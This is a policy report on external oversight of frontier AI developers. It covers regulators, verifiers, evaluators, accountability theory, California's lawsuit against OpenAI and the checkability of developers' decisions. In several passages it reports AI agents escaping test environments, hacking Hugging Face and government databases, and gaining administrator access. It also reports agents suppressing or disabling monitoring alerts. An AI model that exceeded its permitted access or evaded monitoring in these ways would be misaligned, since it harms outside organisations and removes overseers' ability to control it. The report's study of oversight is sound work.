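# External oversight of frontier AI developers: accountability, checkability and capture

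## Who oversees frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, operate computers without a person approving each step. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition usually base it on the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the United States Congress, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses dollar thresholds, which also limit it to a small group of companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives these as more than $100 million of computing for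 training and, where a company offers the system to others, at least $500 million earned from it in the previous year.

External oversight of a frontier AI developer is the examination of its conduct by a body it does not own or direct. The overseer may be a regulator that can impose fines, a nonprofit that tests models by invitation, or a campaign group with no formal powers. The developer holds most of the information these overseers need.

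Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons not to base policy on that information alone. A company may hide a danger it knows about, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years while they held data on the harm their products caused. It may also fail to find a danger, because it has an incentive to stay ignorant of expensive problems and because a large model can do so many things that even an honest search will miss some. Outsiders need the developer's records to detect concealment. To find dangers the developer missed, they need access to the model and enough time to try what the developer did not think of.

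Incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrated the second worry. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that a configuration error had given Anthropic's model internet access. The harm therefore came from the companies' own testing, which is what self-assessment consists of.

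The federal response was the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports two of its pledges: the companies will monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and they will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, notes that the Accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. A signatory could therefore break its pledge to work with an auditor without breaking any law. Two weeks later, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary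 commitments were not enough.

### The kinds of overseer

Some overseers can do more than accept a developer's promises. The table shows what each one can do and where its power comes from.

| Overseer | What it can do | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulators | Demand documents, evaluate models, order restrictions, impose fines | EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
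| State attorneys general | Sue, and seek civil penalties | State statutes such as California's SB 53, and general law | Active in California |
| Registered or designated private verifiers | Audit a client's controls or assess the risks of its models | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Both signed in September 2026; California is still writing the criteria |
| Evaluators admitted by agreement | Test models or review safety practices, as far as the developer allows | Contract | In regular use before major releases; NPR found no common standards for the terms |
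| Company-created boards and trusts | Choose directors, question or delay a release | The company's own governing documents | In place at some developers |
| Civil society organisations | Publish, campaign, advise, go to court | General law | Active, with no right of access to models or records |

The European Commission has the widest powers. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It may request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report,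 though this is a regulator's opinion of its own powers. The Act recommends but does not require that large developers engage outside evaluators, according to NPR.

No American regulator has comparable authority, and California comes closest. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The state attorney general enforces the Act through civil penalties. (The same office sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attacks.) The legislature exempted the incident reports from public records law, so officials can read them but the public can't. It also removed a requirement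 for independent audits starting in 2030, one of several cuts that the committee says were made to address opposition.

Audits came back a year later in a weaker form. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 adds a higher grade, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier must be independent of that company in its operations and management. It may redact its annual filings to the state to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies each redaction and keeps the full version for five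 years.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. To encourage this, earlier versions of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, which a later draft softened to a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This removes the danger of developers buying legal protection from a friendly auditor, but also most of their reason to buy an audit unless something else compels one. Illinois legislators took up outside audits of frontier developers separately, in SB 315.

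In practice, most outside examination depends on the developer's agreement. Evaluators are private groups that test models or review safety practices, usually by arrangement with the developer. A prominent example is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks. Embedded evaluators, a newer variant, have staff who work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September, with the consulting firm Accenture, on terms that raise further questions.

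Bodies created by the developer are borderline cases of external oversight, because the developer set their powers. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect members of the company's board, and OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the power to delay a release. Whether they count as external depends on whether the company can dissolve them, replace their members or withhold information from them.

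Civil society organisations, meaning non-state and non-commercial bodies that claim to act for a cause or a group of people, are clearly external to the developers but have no power to compel anything. The new statutes give them little more than a chance to be heard. Under SB 813, consumer, labour and civil society groups are among those the state agency consults "as appropriate", while the working groups that help write the standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

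### Laws and bills in December 2026

Much of this may change within months. In September Governor Gavin Newsom convened four outside experts to advise on California's AI safety laws, and the state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI models to design their successors.

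The proposals on verifiers go furthest beyond current law. California would license verifiers, could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise, and would consider having state officials assign evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals bind no one until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) says legislators return on 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly once he takes office in January. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, although Newsom has ordered it to go faster.

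New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Congress could add to these state laws or override them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. It would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations in those areas. Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, published an outline on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive, but no bill text has followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy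 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president, which makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

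The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but as worded, it seems not to cover the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

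Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to the Finnish foreign ministry, cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not join.

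In Paris on 9 November, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a second, milder text alongside nine governments, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. All parties endorse independent third-party evaluation in general terms. But developers commit to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which is little more than continuing their current practice. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

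### What outside scrutiny needs

A required outside examination can still be poor. Enron's external auditors, for example, failed to report the fraud that brought the company down. With that case in mind, Anderljung and colleagues drew up ASPIRE, an early list of what scrutiny of frontier models needs: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Progress on these six items has varied widely in the three years since.

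Proportionality is the principle most fully adopted in law. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. But both define size by computing power and revenue, which are cruder measures than the paper proposed. The paper also called for scrutiny to depend on how novel a model is and how many people it may affect, and to rise or fall as testing reveals what the model can do.

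SB 813 now makes expertise a criterion for designation, at least on paper. The European Commission has the legal power to obtain access, while almost everyone else needs a contract to get it.

Independence is harder to score because it has several parts. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer must give up some control over four decisions: who examines it and for what pay, which questions and methods are in scope, how much access the examiner gets, and what happens to the results. SB 813 addresses part of the first by banning payment that depends on the outcome, and protects the verifier's freedom to reach its own conclusions. But the developer still chooses whom to hire. A verifier that reports honestly will be paid but may not be hired again, so the November proposal to have officials assign evaluators matters more than any rule about fees.

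Resources for external scrutiny have declined. The 2023 paper recommended at least six months of external scrutiny before the release of a frontier model. NPR reports that in 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. A voluntary industry standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Law can do least about the searching attitude, by which the paper means a determination to find unknown problems instead of working through a checklist. The paper warns that developers can game fixed tests, as Volkswagen did when it built cars to meet emissions limits only during testing. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,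 the California legislator behind AB 1405, holds that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. They may both be right, because a mandate can guarantee that an examination takes place, but how hard the examiner looks will depend on whom the examiner has reason to please.

These laws leave three questions open. Who does an overseer answer to if the company pays it and the state only keeps it on a register? How far can someone outside the company's control check what the developer decided and why? And who can capture the overseer, so that it serves the company or some other particular interest instead of the public?

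## What it means for an overseer to be accountable

Scholars of government use "accountable" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it is often just praise for good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but a forum can equally be a court, a professional body or a licensing agency that deals with AI companies.

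The word "may" matters in this definition. A forum that listens to a good explanation and does nothing has still held the actor to account, provided it could have done something. A forum that never had that power has not held the actor to account, even if the actor explained itself.

Transparency, responsibility and control all resemble accountability, and people often accept one of them in its place. Political scientist Robert Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* argues that the people who hold someone to account must have information and be able to impose sanctions. Transparency alone meets only the first condition, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety rules, illustrates. The policy used to contain a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. According to Just Security's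 *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), the pledge virtually disappeared in a February 2026 revision. Anyone could compare the two versions, and Anthropic's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". But he gave this explanation voluntarily, and readers who found it weak could do little more than cancel a subscription.

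Responsibility is a duty, which a person can have without answering to any forum. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, once wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). They may well mean it, but humanity cannot summon them to a hearing. Dutch has separate words for responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) and accountability (*verantwoording*), both from the verb "to answer" (Bovens, *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, 2007).

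Control is the power to change what someone does, whether or not they have explained themselves. Anthropic's shareholders have some control over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects members of the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, write that shareholders keep "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". Shareholders could use those powers to overturn a decision without having to ask for the trustees' reasons or weigh them.

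### Two levels of accountability

A developer is accountable to its overseer, and the overseer should be accountable to someone else. In Bovens's terms, the overseer is the forum in the first relationship and the actor in the second.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, holds OpenAI to account and is himself held to account by others. He can serve the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, and can take it to court. In May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wrote to ask him to revisit his office's deal with OpenAI. The deal had allowed the company to complete its for-profit restructuring, and the coalition believed it did not adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition could question and judge Bonta but had no power to penalise him. California's voters have that power because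 they elect him.

When a company invites its own evaluators, they are more accountable to it than it is to them. In the same week as California's lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, and that Apollo will look for models that could covertly work against their developers' intentions. These groups can question OpenAI, as far as the agreements allow, and reach a judgment, but they cannot impose consequences. OpenAI decides whether to invite them back, so it is the forum that can most effectively hold them to account. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Such work may be valuable, but it is closer to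 technical help than to oversight.

### To whom an overseer answers

Political scientists disagree about who is entitled to hold a powerful body to account. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models. The participation model gives this right to the people affected by the body's actions, while the delegation model gives it to those who entrusted the body with its powers.

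The delegation and participation models of accountability can give standing to quite different people. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. Australians never entrusted OpenAI with anything, so they have standing only under the participation model. The California attorney general, who is now suing the company over such incidents, answers to Californians. Australians can't vote for the attorney general, and their interests count only as far as they coincide with those of Californian voters or a judge takes them into account.

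Grant and Keohane also distinguish agents who carry out instructions from authorities who use their own discretion. This matters for overseers because an evaluator who only follows instructions will never look for a danger the instructions left out. An overseer with discretion is more like a trustee, whose forum should ask whether it did its job faithfully and competently, not whether it reached the answer the forum wanted.

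Since there is no world electorate, Grant and Keohane looked for ways of constraining power that do not depend on one. They identify seven mechanisms:

- Hierarchical: a superior can overrule, demote or dismiss a subordinate.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another, as a licensing agency does.
- Fiscal: a funder can demand reports and stop paying.
- Legal: a court can require an organisation to justify its conduct under the law.
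- Market: customers or investors can go elsewhere.
- Peer: other organisations in the field judge the quality of its work and can decline to cooperate with it.
- Reputational: a wider public thinks less of it.

Grant and Keohane considered how well the items on this list apply to multinational corporations and non-governmental organisations as well as states, so the list suits both developers and evaluators. The table applies it to five overseers. The last two columns show which of Bovens's elements are weak or missing, the first when the developer is the actor and the second when the overseer is.

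| Overseer | Source of its role | Mechanisms that act on it | Missing between developer and overseer | Missing between overseer and its own forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | Agreement with the developer | Market, peer, reputational; fiscal where donors pay | Consequences; any duty to explain beyond the agreement | An outside forum entitled to question it or penalise a poor report |
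| Licensed private verifier, as proposed in California | State licence and a client's fee | Supervisory, legal, market | Consequences, unless a regulator acts on its findings | Little on paper; in practice, rules and inspections that do not exist yet |
| European Commission | EU treaties and the AI Act | Supervisory through the European Parliament; legal, fiscal, reputational | Nothing in law, though its powers of enforcement are new | An easy way to challenge a decision not to act |
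| State attorney general | Election and state law | Legal, fiscal, reputational, in addition to elections | Power to impose most penalties without a court | A forum that can order the office to bring a case |
| Company-funded board, on the pattern of Meta's Oversight Board | A charter from the company | Fiscal through the company; peer, reputational | Consequences when the company rejects a recommendation | An outside forum with any formal power over it |

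An overseer subject to more accountability mechanisms is not necessarily a better one. The invited evaluator and the licensed verifier both face market pressure, but their customer is the developer, so an evaluator under strong market accountability may be a worse overseer than one under no market accountability. The table leaves out hierarchical accountability because it works inside each of these bodies, between managers and staff. It helps the public only if the person at the top has a reason to want thorough work.

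### Whether independence and accountability conflict

A state that can revoke a verifier's licence can hold the verifier accountable, but it can also use that power to influence what the verifier writes. Giving up the power would free the verifier from this pressure, but would also leave nobody able to correct it when it is lazy, biased or wrong. On this argument, making an overseer more accountable always makes it somewhat less independent.

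The power to impose consequences gives a forum, the body an overseer answers to, influence over that overseer, but not all influence is equally harmful. An overseer needs independence from those with a stake in its findings, above all the developer, and the forum can be a different party. A verifier can be independent of OpenAI, for example, and still answer to a state agency. The effect of a penalty also depends on what it is for. Penalising a verifier for skipping half its tests encourages it to do them, whatever they show, while penalising it for finding a danger encourages it to stay silent. In practice, a hostile forum can punish an unwelcome finding and call it poor method, so some conflict between accountability and independence remains. It depends on who the forum is, what it wants and what it can punish.

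American financial auditing has the closest working example of a forum for private examiners. Publicly traded companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the Enron fraud, Congress kept this arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors. Its inspectors select audits a firm has finished, read the working papers, question the staff and assess whether the evidence supported the opinion. Each year they inspect every firm with more than 100 publicly traded clients, and they inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing publicly traded companies. This system therefore has all of Bovens's elements, and the board has no stake in whether a particular client looks healthy.

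Inspection gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, but it does not remove that pressure, because a client can still replace an auditor it dislikes. The public sees only part of the result, because the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problems within a year. Former board staff who joined KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this.

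The model would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors of financial auditors can compare the auditors' work with detailed auditing standards, but NPR found no common standards for the terms on which evaluators test AI models. Without a standard for adequate testing, an inspector would have to judge whether the verifier's conclusion seemed right, and that kind of influence endangers the verifier's independence. Standards would therefore have to be set before inspectors are appointed, or at least at the same time.

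An overseer can also account for itself by publishing reasons. Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions on what users may post. The Board publishes its reasons in each case, so that critics can challenge them and the Board can rely on them in later cases. Because the criticism comes after the decision, it gives nobody control over the outcome. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members, count more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave content up or take it down, and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted roughly 75 per cent in whole or in part. The 75 per cent figure is the Board's own, combines full with partial adoption and gives a minor change the same weight as a major one, so it is weak evidence of how far the Board has changed Meta.

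The Board's independence is harder to judge. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, although the Board now does its own recruiting. The Just Security essay, written by a founding member, calls the funding a vulnerability but maintains that it has not compromised the Board. Insiders are likely to know about pressure from the company, but they may not notice which cases they have come to avoid. It is clearer that the Board explains its decisions in public, which OpenAI's safety committee does not do. This format may not suit a frontier developer, because readers can often see the disputed posts for themselves, whereas a decision to delay a model may rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

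Fixed terms also protect overseers. Yoshino and Lemos recommend irrevocable funding and staggered terms, with removal only for cause, and note that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. A trustee on a one-year term must think about reappointment almost immediately. A long, non-renewable term removes that worry, but it also keeps an honest but ineffective member in office until the term ends, because poor judgment is not usually a cause for removal. Whoever sets the terms therefore has to choose how much accountability to give up for independence.

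Judicial review, the power of courts to examine what an official body has done, fits the European Commission best. A developer that the Commission fines under the AI Act can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This protects strongly against an overseer that does too much, but much less against one that does too little, because a member of the public who thinks the Commission was too lenient with a developer will rarely have standing to sue. American law has a similar gap. When Elon Musk named Bonta as a party in his lawsuit over OpenAI, the attorney general asked a federal judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He based part of his argument on the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from many suits in federal court. Such rules are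 reasonable in part because prosecutors who had to defend every decision not to sue would have little time for other work. But regulators that serve the industry tend to do so by failing to act, and courts are least likely to review inaction.

Liability for negligent reports would make verifiers accountable to the people who relied on them. California law provides this only in part. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care to its client and not to investors who read the audit, though people the auditor meant to influence may sue over negligent misstatements. Courts can treat physical injury differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had helped sell them. A court might extend that reasoning to a verifier that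 carelessly certified a dangerous model, but no court has had to decide this for AI. Wide liability would also have drawbacks. Small nonprofits could not afford to insure against a catastrophe, and those that stayed in the field would have a strong incentive to write reports too cautious for anyone to rely on.

All of these replies partly shift the problem to another overseer, since the inspector needs an inspector and the judge a higher court. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane proposes a pluralistic system, in which several mechanisms operate together. The regress does less harm in such a system because no forum has to be perfect. A verifier that fears the licensing agency, the courts and damage to its reputation is harder to pressure than one that fears only the agency, as long as the developer does not have leverage over all three.

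### Supervisors with wide discretion

A more sceptical view is that such elaborate accountability may not be necessary. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defends regulatory supervision, in which governments give their staff the power to gather information and considerable discretion in how to use it, as in bank supervision. Wills argues that supervisors often use their power effectively, even though they sometimes face limited accountability or oversight.

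Wills thinks supervision is justified only if no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks frontier AI developers meet this test, because no other form of regulation can secure the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers.

If one takes seriously the harms that developers warn of, the condition about importance is the easiest to accept. Whether supervision can work depends on whom governments can hire. As late as November 2025, Bonta was only announcing plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A supervisor with broad powers but no staff who understand the training runs will end up relying on the developer's explanations.

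Wills's claim that lightly accountable supervisors often succeed is also hard to check, because a developer that supervisors steered away from a disaster looks the same from outside as one that was never near it. The argument doesn't carry over to private verifiers either. It concerns public servants, who are constrained by civil service rules, legislative budgets, and ministers or governors who can lose office. Private verifiers would have the same discretion with far fewer constraints.

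The remaining claim is that nothing else will work. One alternative is ordinary law enforcement after the event, which California is now trying.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. He brought two claims, both under general law. One alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, which in law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

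The California Attorney General's Office centres its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, and the state calls those statements misleading. The complaint also describes attacks on code repositories and foreign government databases, and one on OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained administrator-level access.

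OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and this figure has attracted most of the attention. In a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which may lead readers to imagine 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) more carefully describes them as cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

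So far, OpenAI has defended itself only in statements to the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. But OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab shares, and the state has to argue that the problem was foreseeable.

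The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself at all. According to the complaint, it answered the state's subpoenas with a little material that was already public, some "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) stresses the charge that the company withheld the full list of incidents it knows about. Myrow reports that Pusateri told reporters OpenAI has not stonewalled, has briefed the office several times, and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings and still leave detailed questions unanswered. An outsider who has seen neither the questions nor the replies cannot tell which account is fairer.

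Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. Besides the count of 80, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will have noticed, and if their disclosures can be used to sue them, they may decide to record less or to tell regulators only what the law requires. The usual remedy is a duty to report, with a penalty for concealment. California's SB 53 imposes such a duty for critical safety incidents, but it may not cover a loss of control in testing that harms nobody.

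The state is asking the court for injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation apiece against the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be much larger if it counted misleading statements or misled customers instead. By contrast, the maximum for a single European Commission fine on a provider is always at least €15 million. The state may also struggle to recover profits, because some of the models in the attack were unreleased and it is unclear what OpenAI earned by testing them carelessly.

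The injunction California seeks matters most. It would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge who granted it would be doing part of a supervisor's job without a supervisor's staff, and would need someone to report on whether OpenAI complied.

California also has revenue at risk when it oversees AI developers. The Los Angeles Times cites an August finding that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who sued under those circumstances was not protecting the state's revenue, at least on that occasion.

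Other authorities are moving more slowly. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years. California's case is also at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated the accusations but reported no new step in court (relayed in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*).

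Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would go beyond anything the subpoenas have yielded so far, but it depends on the case lasting long enough. A settlement before trial could leave most of the records undisclosed.

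## What makes a developer's decision checkable

Most people who want to know whether a developer acted sensibly can't order it to hand over its records, as a court can, so what they can find out depends on how checkable its decision is. Checkability is the degree to which someone outside the developer's control can establish whether a claim or decision is what the developer says it is. It can exist without accountability. For example, a student who repeats a published test and gets a different result has checked the developer's claim, even though the developer owes the student no explanation. Accountability without checkability is more dangerous, because a forum that can't tell a true explanation from a false one may reward the developer that gives the most persuasive explanation.

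Outsiders can often check one part of a decision and not another. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a good example. It ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to a blog post on its security content, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In one section Anthropic considered automated research and development, meaning the use of its models to build their successors, and rated the risk as low. Anyone who wants to check that rating has to ask about four things:

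- The facts: how much faster was Anthropic's research going, and how much of the gain came from AI?
- The rule: what level of acceleration had Anthropic said it would treat as a warning?
- The application: given the facts, had its models reached that level?
- The merit of the rule: is that a sensible level at which to become worried?

The rule is the easiest of these to check. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone could see when the company dropped its pledge on safeguards. But a published rule can still be vague. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, and people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether the acceleration is dramatic. Outsiders can also argue about whether the rule is a good one, although the best arguments need facts about how dangerous faster progress would be.

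The facts are mostly inside the company, in test scores for unreleased models, training records and staff experience. The application depends on these facts, so outsiders who can't check them can't check it either. A developer's honesty doesn't solve this problem, because an honest developer can also be mistaken. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. It then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is, so readers who had trusted the old rating had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

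Outsiders can sometimes work out an unpublished fact from a published one. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, used this figure to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Coding is only part of research, so the gain must be less than eightfold. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Under all of them, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics, but no second person did. Readers can change any of the assumptions and redo the calculation, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the eightfold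 figure.

### A ladder of checkability

The table ranks what a developer or evaluator can give the public, from the least checkable to the most.

| What the public gets | What a reader can do with it | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | Look for contradictions with its other statements | The developer's honesty, and its ability to notice its own mistakes |
| An evaluator's verdict | Consider the evaluator's record and whom it depends on | The evaluator's judgment, and the material the developer supplied |
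| A verdict with reasons | Test whether the reasoning holds together | That the evaluator described the evidence fairly and left out nothing important |
| Evidence transparency: enough published evidence to judge the conclusion | Reach a different conclusion from the same evidence | That the evidence is genuine and complete |
| Results that others can reproduce | Repeat the work | Very little, as far as the question tested goes |

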